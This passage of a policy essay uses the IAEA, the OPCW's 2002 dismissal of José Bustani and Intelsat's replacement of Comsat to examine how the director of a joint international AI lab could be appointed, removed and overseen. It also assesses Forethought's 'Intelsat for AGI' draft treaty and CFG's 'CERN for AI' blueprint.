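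Outsiders can also check the agency's reports. Some member states have spy satellites and intelligence services, and the state under inspection can dispute the reports in public. But if a lab keeps a dangerous model secret, nobody outside can notice what the director leaves out, so the council would need its own experts with permission to test the model.

Part of Article XII.C would work well in a joint AI lab. The lab could require its testers to send serious results to the director and the council at the same time, so the director could not control the timing or wording. It could also define "serious" before testing starts, for instance as a certain score on a test of biological weapons knowledge. People would then argue about the threshold before they knew which model, or whose project, had crossed it.

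Article XII.B of the IAEA's statute, a neglected clause, comes even closer to what a lab needs. The founders expected the agency to hold nuclear material and run operations itself, so the clause requires its inspectors to check that the agency follows its own safety rules and that nobody is diverting its material to military purposes. But the inspectors belong to the director-general's staff, and the clause does not require them to report such problems to the Board. A lab that copied the clause should add that requirement, since the director may be responsible for the problem.

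Under Article IX, members that give the agency nuclear material also cannot dictate which project uses it. The same rule for computing time would prevent the earmarking that limits ESA's director-general. The article's storage rules would work badly for model weights. They require the agency to spread its material across countries so that none holds a large amount. Dividing uranium reduces what any host government can seize, but every full copy of a model's weights is as useful as the original, so storing copies in several countries would give more governments the chance to take one.

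Reserved posts would be riskier in an AI lab than at the IAEA. The agency's nuclear energy department mainly advises on building and running power plants. A deputy in charge of training or computer security at an AI lab could have access to the model weights, and a government that always filled that post would have a permanent opportunity to obtain them. If the founders must share out senior jobs by nationality, they should at least exempt these two.

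The founders of some labs might also ask the director to check whether member governments were using a shared model for purposes they had promised to avoid. Like ElBaradei, the director would then be judging the governments that decide on reappointment, and would need similar protection from any one of them. A ban on seeking another international post while in office would also make sense, because the lab's rules could not stop a government from vetoing that appointment.

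## The OPCW: a director removed in mid-term

The United States waited for ElBaradei's second term to run out before it tried to replace him, but it had not waited with José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In April 2002, at American urging, the member states dismissed Bustani three years before his term was due to end. An international tribunal ruled the following year that they had acted unlawfully, but by then he had been replaced.

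The OPCW, based in The Hague, enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Members must destroy any chemical weapons they own. OPCW inspectors watch them do it and also visit chemical plants. In 2002 the organisation had 145 members. All members belong to its Conference, which appoints the director-general on the recommendation of a 41-member Executive Council. A director-general serves a four-year term and can be reappointed once. Like the IAEA's statute, the convention has no clause on removing the director-general.

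### From early renewal to a demand for resignation

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in May 1997. Three years later the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, extending his term to 12 May 2005. In letters that appear in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), he wrote that the United States had suggested the early renewal. The OPCW's lawyers later told the tribunal that some governments already disliked his management at the time and had accepted him only because nobody else was standing.

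Relations with Washington seemed good well into 2001. That February the secretary of state, Colin Powell, wrote that the OPCW's accomplishments were "very impressive", and in May the American representative publicly thanked Bustani for his "tireless work". But by January 2002 American officials were asking Brazil to recall him. Brazil answered that it had no say in his future. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined this quiet effort. On 28 February the United States asked Bustani directly to resign. The Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* quotes him recalling that John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, visited him and gave him 24 hours to leave.

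Bustani argued that the United States had broken the convention's clause against outside instructions by asking Brazil to recall him and by telling him to resign. He was surely right about Brazil, since a government cannot recall an official who does not work for it. His complaint about being told to resign is weaker, because a member that has lost confidence in a director must be able to say so.

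### The American case

Donald Mahley, the American representative, presented the charges to the Conference on 21 April. He said in his *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002) that the Council had discussed problems with Bustani's management at almost every one of its 28 sessions, so Bustani could not claim to be surprised. The OPCW had run a deficit in 2000, and the next year the Council had great difficulty getting "clear, accurate information" about the OPCW's finances. The State Department said that the OPCW was carrying out only 55% of the inspections it had planned for 2002.

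Mahley conceded that Bustani had not caused all the money problems. But he accused Bustani of proposing budgets that governments would never accept, treating staff arbitrarily and showing "disdain" for the Council. Mahley said Bustani liked to argue that he had 145 bosses but did not seem to think he was accountable to any of them.

An American paper of 1 March had gone further, alleging that Bustani had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries whose governments had complained to him. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee.

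Mahley's most damaging claim concerned the same post. He said that on 5 April the United States had received a private document in which Bustani offered to replace Gee with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if that would make the special session unnecessary. On the same day, Bustani had assured foreign ministers that he would never give large contributors special treatment. In a statement dated 22 April (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, 2002), Bustani replied that neither he nor his personal staff knew of the document, and that if it existed, nobody in the secretariat had prepared it. It remains unclear who wrote it. If the offer was genuine, Bustani was willing to trade a senior post for keeping his own job, and his talk of independence deserves much less respect.

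### Bustani's answer

Bustani denied any mismanagement and blamed the members for the shortage of money. The OPCW's budget included the fees it expected countries with chemical weapons to pay for inspections of their destruction work. In 2000 one country did not carry out the destruction it had planned, so there were no inspections to charge for. In 2001 some members paid so late that the OPCW could spend only €56 million of the €59.6 million due to it. He added that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget and itself owed €1.6 million. Auditors had reported no mismanagement, and every chief financial officer since 1993 had been an American nominated by Washington.

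*Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US audit agency GAO, found that the OPCW did not base its budgets on accurate forecasts of income and spending, and that the resulting shortfalls had reduced inspections. This supports the complaint about poor budgeting. But the report called the weaknesses "inherent" and found that the OPCW still had no comprehensive plan to correct them. It was published in October, six months after Bustani had left, so replacing him had evidently not solved the problem.

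On the charge of punitive inspections, Bustani said that he could not choose the sites and that every inspection plan needed four signatures. In March 2001 he had decided to fit all 25 of that year's planned industry inspections into two months, but he said his only aim was to get more of the programme done.

He thought the real objection was that he treated all members alike. In his speech of 21 April (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, 2002), he said that one member had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. He had also insisted that inspectors get the same access in every country.

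Bustani had also been trying to bring Iraq into the convention. Membership would have given OPCW inspectors a role there while Iraq was refusing to readmit the UN's weapons inspectors. Bustani pointed out that the Security Council itself had called on Iraq to join, and that the OPCW's members had told him to recruit every country. The United States complained that he had volunteered his inspectors over members' objections and was interfering in the Security Council's business.

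Bustani and others have come to see Iraq as the main reason for his removal. A 2005 investigation in the Sun Journal noted that, according to an official British document, Tony Blair had agreed two weeks before the vote to join an eventual American attack on Iraq. The timing suggests a link, and the American paper of 1 March confirms that Iraq was among the grievances, but neither shows that Iraq outweighed the quarrels over money and staff. Mahley said that the United States had explained its view of the director-general's role to Bustani as early as 1998.

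### Two votes under different rules

In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to pass a no-confidence motion calling on Bustani to resign, but the motion failed. The United States then won the support of the third of the membership it needed to call a special session of the Conference. Much of what happened next follows from the two bodies' voting rules, which Stanič (2004) gives in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*.

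| | Executive Council, March 2002 | Conference, 22 April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 41 | 145 |
| In favour | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Majority required | Two thirds of all members (28) | Two thirds of those voting for or against (37) |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

An abstention in the Council had the same effect as a vote against the motion, but in the Conference it made the motion easier to pass. Bustani had warned foreign ministers of this on 2 April, telling them that governments that wanted to keep him would have to vote no. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted no, he would have kept his post.

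The Council's motion would have passed under the Conference's rule, with 17 of the 22 votes cast. CERN and ESA require two thirds of all member states for a dismissal. Under that rule, the Conference would have needed 97 votes, and it had 48. According to the Acronym Institute, it was unclear beforehand which majority applied, because the convention did not mention removal. The Conference used its ordinary rule for matters of substance.

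Money also affected the vote. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the country had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani told the Conference that €6 million of the American contribution for 2002 was still unpaid. He asked whether that was too high a price for the organisation's independence, and some governments may well have thought it was.

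According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002), Canada, Japan, India and most European members voted for removal. Brazil, Russia, China, Mexico, Iran, Cuba and Belarus voted against, and France abstained. India had changed its position within a month. In March it had abstained and made a strong speech in Bustani's support, according to *US Unilateralism*, an account by the British member of parliament Lynne Jones.

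The dismissal took effect immediately. Although the members had just removed Bustani for endangering the OPCW, the Conference's Swiss chairman then praised him for making it "one of the foremost multilateral disarmament Organisations" (OPCW, 2002).

### Whether the tribunal could hear the case

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which later ruled against ITER in several staff disputes. The tribunal issued *Judgment No. 2232* on 16 July 2003. The judges spent more than half of their reasoning on the OPCW's argument that the tribunal had no authority to decide the case.

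The OPCW had accepted the tribunal's authority over complaints from "staff members". Its lawyers argued that the director-general was not a staff member, because staff were subject to his authority and he could not be subject to his own. The judges pointed to the convention's clause against outside instructions, which was written to protect his independence and refers to "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff". This wording helped to establish that he was an international civil servant with a right to sue.

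The lawyers also pointed out that nothing in Bustani's contract gave the tribunal a role. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had added such a provision to its own director-general's contract in 1999. The judges thought UNESCO had sensibly removed a doubt, but they did not accept that an organisation excluded the tribunal simply by not having the provision.

A harder objection was that the Conference had taken a political decision, and that a court for employment disputes should not review the acts of an organisation's highest political body. The tribunal had previously declined to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's governing conference. The judges said that case was different because it did not concern the dismissal of an individual. They held that ending one official's appointment early was an administrative decision whichever body took it, "even if it is based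 on political considerations".

Finally, staff normally had to go through an internal appeals council before they could go to the judges. Bustani would have had to complain to a body that worked under the director-general, and his successor would have made the final decision. Both sides agreed that this was absurd, and the judges let him bring his case to them directly.

### Why "lack of confidence" was not enough

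The judges rejected some of Bustani's arguments. They found that the members had called the special session properly and that the Conference had wide powers over the OPCW's affairs. But they objected to the grounds for dismissal. Mahley had made fairly specific charges, but the decision the members adopted referred only to "the lack of confidence in the present Director-General". The judges called the reasons "extremely vague".

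The judges also described independence as essential to international organisations and their staff. A fixed term helps to protect the head of an organisation. If the body that appoints a director could also end the term early at its "unfettered discretion", officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". The judges accepted that dismissal might exceptionally be lawful for grave misconduct, but even then the director would have to be able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the charges against him only to the governments that were about to vote on them.

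The tribunal therefore set the dismissal aside. It did not decide whether Bustani had managed the OPCW badly, or whether, as he claimed, the Conference had misused its authority by giving in to an American threat over money. It did write that the members had "felt bound" to act at the "insistent request" of the United States.

Bustani had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he promised to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He had not asked for his job back. The tribunal awarded him €50,000 for moral injury, €5,000 in costs, and the pay he would have earned until 12 May 2005, minus what he had received on leaving.

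### An employee or the holder of a political office

Lawyers disagreed about the judgment. *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, objects that the judges treated the director-general, as far as possible, as "simply an employee" and gave little attention to his constitutional role. The head of an international organisation has a contract, but is also part of how the members govern it. Choosing the head is among the few strong controls the members have, and a court for staff complaints had overruled them on it. A director the members no longer trust may also be unable to do the job, whatever a court decides about the contract.

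The day after the vote, Mahley had taken this view to its conclusion in an unusually pure statement of the principal-agent account. His *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002) compared the Conference to a company's shareholders, the Executive Council to its board, and the director-general to a chief executive who "serves at their pleasure". Mahley did not want a mere functionary. He thought a director-general should have "reasonable managerial freedom" but should not "push the boundaries" on controversial issues.

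The comparison with a company has a weakness, because a chief executive does not inspect the shareholders. Bustani's staff inspected American chemical plants, and he was in dispute with the United States over how much they could see. Lawyers who welcomed the judgment thought it protected an organisation's autonomy from its own members. A director who knows that a large contributor can organise a dismissal at any time is unlikely to be as strict with that contributor as with everyone else.

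As the critics say, the tribunal relied on Bustani's status as an employee to hear the case. But its reasons for ruling in his favour concerned the office much more than the contract, since it held that dismissal at will would damage the organisation. Calling the post political doesn't settle how easy removal should be either, because judges also hold public office, and most countries make them hard to dismiss for that reason.

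### What the judgment could not repair

The Conference had appointed an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, as director-general on 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint. When the judgment arrived a year later, nobody proposed to remove Pfirter. In October 2003 the members merely "noted" the ruling, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2003), and told their lawyers to negotiate a settlement. They reserved the right to ask the tribunal to reconsider the damages if the negotiations failed. A cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003), records that Brazil demanded immediate payment, Canada doubted the tribunal's jurisdiction, and the United States wanted to explore reducing the sum.

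The damages were also too small to discourage governments from doing the same again. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) set Pfirter's net base salary at up to $142,813 a year. If Bustani had earned about the same, his lost base pay came to roughly $440,000. The United States contributed €12 million a year, so even with allowances, it was far cheaper for the OPCW to dismiss Bustani unlawfully than to lose American funding. The organisation also had to pay the damages from its own budget, so Brazil and the other opponents of the dismissal shared the cost.

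Late compensation is still the usual remedy. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that in February 2026 the same tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two deputy directors-general whose contracts its head had ended in 2021.

The judgment established that the head of an organisation could challenge a dismissal in court, and that a political body could not avoid review just by calling its decision political. It gave future directors a better argument against pressure to resign, and governments a reason to collect evidence before a vote. But the OPCW's members did not then write a removal procedure into the director's terms. Pfirter's terms, which they had set before the judgment, let him resign on six months' notice and gave the organisation no matching right to dismiss him. The OPCW (2021) still relied on those terms when it renewed the appointment of a later director-general,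 Fernando Arias.

### Writing a dismissal clause

If a treaty expressly allows dismissal, as CERN's and ESA's do, a director could not argue that the members lacked the power to act. A lawyer could still cite the tribunal's broad words about "unfettered discretion" to challenge the dismissal, but a court would probably hesitate to override a power the founders had plainly granted. It might, however, require reasons and a fair hearing.

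If the founders of a joint AI lab leave removal out of the treaty, they may therefore end up with removal for cause anyway, and a court would have to work out the grounds and procedure after the dismissal. It would be better to write them down at the start. Grounds might include giving anyone unauthorised access to model weights or hiding a dangerous test result from the council. "Lack of confidence" should not be among them, because it would let the council remove the director at its discretion.

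A clause of this kind also has to work quickly. Nearly 15 months passed between Bustani's dismissal and the judgment. An AI lab could not let a director suspected of leaking model weights keep access to them for anywhere near that long. The clause could let the council suspend the director immediately, on full pay, while an independent panel decided the case by a fixed deadline. Until the panel ruled, the council could appoint only an acting director, so that a director who won the case could return to the job.

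## Intelsat and the AI treaty modelled on it: a manager from the largest member

Intelsat's members jointly owned a global network of communications satellites. For its first 12 years, Intelsat had no director-general, and a private American company, Comsat, ran the network. Comsat also cast the United States' votes, by far the largest bloc, in the body that was supposed to supervise it. The other members eventually replaced Comsat with an international Director General. A proposal published in January 2026 would model an AI project on Intelsat and again leave the work to companies.

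### Comsat's three roles

The US Congress created Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, in 1962. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government wanted a quick victory in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network serving only rich countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers got half of Comsat's shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six directors, and the US president appointed three more.

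In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim treaty, which Her Majesty's Stationery Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Article VIII named Comsat as the manager. Comsat had to follow the policies of the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, Intelsat's council. But the treaty included no procedure for choosing another manager and stayed in force until the members agreed on a permanent treaty, so they had to renegotiate the whole arrangement to remove Comsat.

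Each member's votes on the committee matched its share of the investment, which the negotiators had based on expected use of the satellites. According to Forethought, the United States started with about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so Comsat could pass them alone.

The treaty also listed 14 matters that needed more support, including budgets, the type of satellite and Comsat's pay as manager. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat needed some allies, but opponents could stop it only if they gathered more than 27 of the other members' 40 points. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin for some of these matters fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, enough for Comsat to win with their support, so the Europeans could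 delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

Comsat was a company with shareholders, and it managed the satellites. It also represented the United States in Intelsat (COMSAT News, 1969) and held most of the votes on the committee that reviewed its work as manager.

The American government could also influence Intelsat through Comsat. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of State Department papers from late 1968, records a Swiss and French complaint that a US regulator had interfered with the Intelsat III satellite programme after the members had agreed on it. The United States responded by exempting Comsat from the regulator's rules on buying equipment when it acted as Intelsat's manager. It also set up a system for giving Comsat timely government "guidance". Much of this guidance probably concerned how Comsat should vote, which a government could properly discuss with its own representative.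 But Comsat also ran the satellites, and no clause like Article 100 of the UN Charter separated the two roles.

Military work was another possible conflict. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reports on a tour of four European capitals in early 1964. The American visitors showed their hosts the draft treaty and also discussed a plan for Comsat to share a satellite system with the US Defense Department.

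But Comsat did the job well. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the treaty, and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Forethought also notes that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The objections in the State Department papers are mainly about who controlled the manager, not how well it performed.

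### How the other members replaced Comsat

The interim treaty committed its members to negotiate a permanent one, which they hoped to have in force by January 1970. The United States had accepted this in exchange for a quick agreement on favourable terms. Everyone thought the American lead in technology would shrink, so the Europeans could expect better terms later.

The American proposal of October 1967, reprinted in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, would have kept Comsat as manager but had it employ people from other member countries. Members could also have changed managers, but the governing body would first have needed two-thirds of its votes to recommend it. An assembly of all members would then have had to approve the change, and the states in favour would have had to hold two-thirds of the investment. The State Department expected the United States to keep more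 than a third of the votes for at least three to five years, which would have let it block a change at either stage.

Britain and France favoured an international manager, although France at one point suggested keeping Comsat for the technical work and putting a secretariat in charge of policy and finance. Canada wanted the assembly to appoint the manager for renewable terms. A group of European countries argued that neither the largest investor nor any two or three of the largest together should be able to block or impose a decision.

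Comsat helped prepare the American position and had a seat on the government's legal committee for the negotiations. In a memorandum of 3 February 1969, it argued against making Intelsat a legal person that could sign its own contracts, partly because the change might have "severe tax consequences" for Comsat. It also warned that some partners saw the idea as a way to reduce Comsat's influence, and that their proposals for an international manager had the same purpose. Comsat was probably right about the partners' motives, but it was advising its government on whether to preserve its own job as manager.

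By then the State Department had concluded that the other members would not accept a permanent American veto. Its papers suggested giving up the veto in return for something of equal value, such as a promise that Comsat would remain manager for a fixed number of years. The eventual agreement looks very much like this trade, though the papers don't prove that anyone negotiated it as one.

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. When it took up proposals for the system's management a year later, Intelsat had 74 members, according to COMSAT (1970). Japan and Australia put forward the compromise on which the delegates based their final text. The members opened the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) for signature on 20 August 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. It moved control away from Comsat in stages:

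| Period | Who ran Intelsat |
|---|---|
| August 1964 to February 1973 | Comsat, as the manager named in the treaty |
| From February 1973 | Comsat, on a six-year contract, with a Secretary General for legal and administrative work |
| From 31 December 1976 at the latest | A Director General, who replaced the Secretary General and supervised Comsat |
| From February 1979 | The Director General, after Comsat's contract had ended |

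The Secretary General was deliberately given little power. He could watch Comsat negotiate major contracts but not take part, and Article XII barred him from supervising Comsat or coming between it and the Board of Governors. But Comsat had to give him all the information he needed to keep the Board informed about its performance. The members therefore had their own source of information about Comsat almost four years before they had an official with authority over it.

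Under Article XI, the Board appoints the Director General, subject to confirmation by the Assembly of Parties, in which each state has one vote. The Board can remove the Director General without the Assembly, but only for cause. The OPCW's members had no such clause to rely on when they dismissed Bustani. Article XI doesn't define "cause" or set the length of a term. It also doesn't forbid the Director General to take instructions from governments, and requires only that he avoid actions "incompatible with" his responsibilities to Intelsat.

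The new voting rules also ended Comsat's majority. No Governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. If the Board could not agree unanimously, it could take an important decision in either of two ways:

- At least four Governors voted in favour, and together they held two-thirds of the votes.
- All the Governors except three voted in favour, however many votes they held.

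With 40% of the votes, the United States could defeat any proposal by itself under the first rule. Under the second, it needed three other Governors to join it. If removing the Director General counted as an important decision, the United States could not have kept one in office by itself, whereas any single member can at ITER.

Intelsat continued to use contractors. Article XI required the Director General to contract out technical and operational work "to the maximum extent practicable", and the contractors could come from various countries. But an official who worked for all the members now negotiated the contracts and checked the results.

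### A draft treaty for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The project would build artificial general intelligence, and eventually AI far more capable than people. Five of its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to producing advanced chips. Taiwan, the most important chip manufacturer, could join later, but it would not be a founder because Forethought hopes China will join too.

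Members would agree not to train frontier models, the most capable AI systems, outside the project without its approval. Each country's votes would depend on its equity, or share of ownership, which the draft divides as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing", which have not trained large models without permission or attacked members | 10% |
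| Later investors, including companies, which would get no votes | 23% |

One or more companies would develop the AI under contract. Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

A board of governors would supervise the work, with a seat for every country that had provided more than 1% of the investment. The eight smaller founders would average less than 2% each, so one as small as New Zealand might not get a seat. The draft sets a higher voting threshold for a list of major decisions:

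- which company gets the contract
- limits on the principles that the AI follows, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to give a company the intellectual property and the right to sell products based on it
- whether to refuse a country that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
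- changes to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's rules

The board would also need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a safety policy for AI development.

The draft creates no director. Its section on management is a single sentence providing for the contract with one or more companies. The draft includes no international staff to supervise the contractor, not even an equivalent of Intelsat's Secretary General. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, would give its lab a director. In Forethought's design, the closest equivalent would be the contractor's chief executive, whom the company's own board would appoint and could dismiss. The member states would have no say in either decision unless they wrote one into the contract.

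### Counting the votes

An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States could pass one alone with its 52%, and the other countries could not pass one without it even if they bought all the remaining equity. Any decision not on the list of major decisions is ordinary. That seems to include the yearly budget, the timing and size of training runs, and the routine supervision of the contractor, as long as they comply with the safety policy.

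Forethought gives two different rules for major decisions. Its summary of the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders. Under the summary's rule, the United States would need five other founders to agree, and any four could together stop it from deploying a model. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The difference may be an oversight, since Forethought says it wants "meaningful constraints on US power" in the most important decisions and expects many of its details to be wrong. But it matters a great deal, because if all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points under the treaty's rule. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so the United States would need nearly all of their votes or some from other countries.

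It might not need anyone, however, if companies bought much of the equity on sale. Companies get no votes, and the draft doesn't specify whether the board would then recalculate each country's share. Suppose that it does, that companies buy the whole 23%, and that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The voting equity would shrink to 77%, and the United States would have:

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

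That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. It would need an ally again if companies bought fewer than 22 of the 23 points, leaving more than one to other countries.

It would be easier to reach two-thirds if the equity for countries in good standing carried no votes, which is also unclear. The table shows the American share in each case, assuming that the board recalculates the votes:

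| Equity without votes | US share of the votes | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | No |
| 23% held by companies | 67.5% | Yes |
| 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
| 10% for countries in good standing, 12% held by companies | 66.7% | Yes, exactly |
| 10% for countries in good standing, 23% held by companies | 77.6% | Yes |

The project could also start in this position. Forethought proposes selling the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold equity carries no votes either, the United States would have 67.5% before the first sale. The board would probably choose its first contractor and set the AI's basic principles around then.

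The 1964 treaty avoided this problem by requiring the largest member's votes plus a fixed number of other votes on 14 listed matters. Comsat therefore needed another member's support on those matters, however large the American share became. Forethought could solve the problem by copying that rule or by putting the requirement for six founders into the AI treaty.

The voting rules would also let the contractor keep its contract as long as it satisfied the United States, even if every other member objected. The choice of company is a major decision, but it isn't clear whether ending a contract is one too. If it is, the other countries could not reach two-thirds without the United States, so it could protect the contractor. If it is an ordinary decision, the United States could end the contract alone.

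### Why Forethought accepts American control

Forethought's main argument is that the United States would refuse anything less. American companies lead in AI, and Forethought thinks the likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States or its companies control completely. Allies would then have no vote on deployment or the AI's principles. A say in a few decisions would be an improvement, and the United States might grant it because it would give up little. In return it would get money, talent and a more secure supply of chips.

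The second argument is speed. The negotiators of 1964 signed a treaty only two years after the law that created Comsat, because they kept the group small and left the hardest questions for later. Forethought's draft is likewise an interim arrangement. The members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Letting one country settle routine matters should also make the project faster, and ITER's history suggests that speed matters a lot.

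But the promise to renegotiate may be worth less than it was in 1964. Intelsat's other members replaced Comsat after their bargaining position had improved, as everyone had expected. Forethought recognises that American dominance in AI might grow instead, and that the United States would then be less willing to trade away later influence. If AI speeds up AI research, the allies could be much weaker by the time talks on a permanent agreement began. The draft has no provision for the members missing the deadline.

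Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the founders consented. These measures might protect the smaller founders more than their votes do. But Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

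Forethought also worries about bureaucracy, the concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be, and it admits that the plan would leave most of the world's population underrepresented. Since writing the proposal, it has become more hesitant about any international AGI project, partly because AI may speed up its own development less dramatically than Forethought had expected, and partly because companies may have enough commercial reason to make their AI follow human intentions. It does not currently plan to take this line of research further.

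### Whom the contractor would obey

Comsat's history suggests a more specific objection, that a contractor answers first to its own government and shareholders. The draft treaty would prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country, but it has no such rule for the company that trains it. An American contractor would have to obey American law, and its executives would owe their jobs to a board that wanted a return on investment. They would not be international civil servants, and the voting rules would give them strong reason to listen to the US government.

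The conflict could be more serious than it was at Comsat. Intelsat's members could tell whether their telephone calls were getting through, but governments find it hard to check safety tests. The contractor might also profit from deploying the model early, especially if it hoped to get the right to sell it. Dividing the weights among nine countries would protect stored copies, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and the contractor's staff would run it.

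The defence of using a contractor is that governments don't have people who can do this work. AI companies do, just as Comsat had the people to build a satellite network in five years. A project that hired its own researchers instead might start late and produce worse models. A project that used contractors could hire two or more companies and have them check each other's tests, although if they were all American they would still be under the same government.

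This defence justifies paying a company to train the models, but it doesn't justify leaving out an international official to supervise the company. Intelsat's Director General managed contractors on behalf of all the members, and the director of an AI project could do the same with a small expert staff. Comsat had to give Intelsat's Secretary General access to information, but the Secretary General had no power to supervise Comsat. The contract for an AI project could give its director both the access and the power. Intelsat's members waited 12 years for such an official, and an AI project should have one before it signs its first contract.

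## The "CERN for AI" blueprint: an autonomous director under a board of governments

CFG's blueprint of early 2025 gives the director of its proposed European lab more freedom over staff and research than the heads of CERN and ESA have, whereas Forethought's plan has no director. The European lab would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Its founding members would be EU states and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The blueprint seems to be the most detailed published plan for the head of a joint AI lab, but it doesn't specify how long the director would serve or what would be required to remove them.

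### What the director would control

The lab would start with five directors: an Executive Director and the heads of research, infrastructure, security and operations. They would make all internal decisions together, but the Executive Director could overrule, hire and dismiss the other four. At CERN and ESA, the council has to approve senior appointments. CFG thinks the lab will work efficiently only if its head can choose the team.

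The five directors would also approve research programmes, which at CERN takes the votes of two thirds of the member states. CFG's clearest limit is that at least 25% of computing and staff spending must go to foundational research, such as finding out how AI models reach their answers. CFG expects resources to shift towards quick results without this rule.

Each programme would have its own director, with wide freedom to run it. CFG took this idea from ARPA, the American military research agency that created the forerunner of the internet, and ARIA, a similar British agency founded in 2023. A new programme director would spend three months refining a plan with a panel of outside experts, who would then advise the leadership on whether to approve it. Once the plan was approved, the programme director could award grants, set challenges and choose partners for the programme's five to seven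 years. Closed in-house teams would do the most sensitive work.

The Executive Director could not add layers of management without the governments' permission. CFG wants to limit bureaucracy, but the rule also protects programme directors from an Executive Director who might otherwise control them through middle managers. It is a little odd that the Executive Director could usually start a research programme without the same permission.

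So much freedom would make the director hard to judge. CFG would accept only about 10% of programmes succeeding, provided the successes were big enough. If most of them failed, governments would struggle to tell whether the director was taking sensible risks or choosing programmes badly.

### Why politicians would sit on the board

The lab's council would be a Member Representative Board, with one political delegate from each country. The European Commission might also have a seat, to break ties. Each government would nominate its delegate, but a supermajority would have to approve each nominee. The board would appoint the Executive Director and replace him or her "if necessary". It would also set the terms of membership and approve major decisions to scale up or release models. The leadership would report to the board every quarter, and the board would stay out of daily operations.

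CFG borrowed much of the lab's structure from ARIA but rejected a board of scientists, industry leaders or EU staff. It argues that AI is already political, and that a board that appeared neutral would encourage governments to exert their influence covertly. The IAEA's reserved posts support this argument. With political delegates, it is at least clear whom each one represents.

But ITER's governments also had open seats on its council, and they put their own people into the management anyway. CFG's best protection against this is the Executive Director's control over hiring, which would leave governments no formal say in the choice of deputies. Governments could still apply pressure informally, as some did at CERN over jobs for their nationals. The governance chapter of CFG's blueprint has no clause forbidding staff to take instructions from governments, so the founders would need to add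 one.

CFG praises ESA for separating the council's strategic oversight from the director-general's authority over operations. ESA has not always kept the two separate, as its members' choice of rocket companies showed. CFG warns against governments favouring their own industries in this way, but its funding plan leaves some room for it. Countries that host computing centres could pay for them directly, and companies could fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. Companies would have only an advisory role in governance, but a director who needed their money would have reason to listen to them. Most of the early funding would be firmly committed, which should limit the problem for the first three years.

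### Two boards of experts

CFG adds two boards of independent experts that would report directly to the governments' board, so that governments would not depend on the leadership's quarterly reports.

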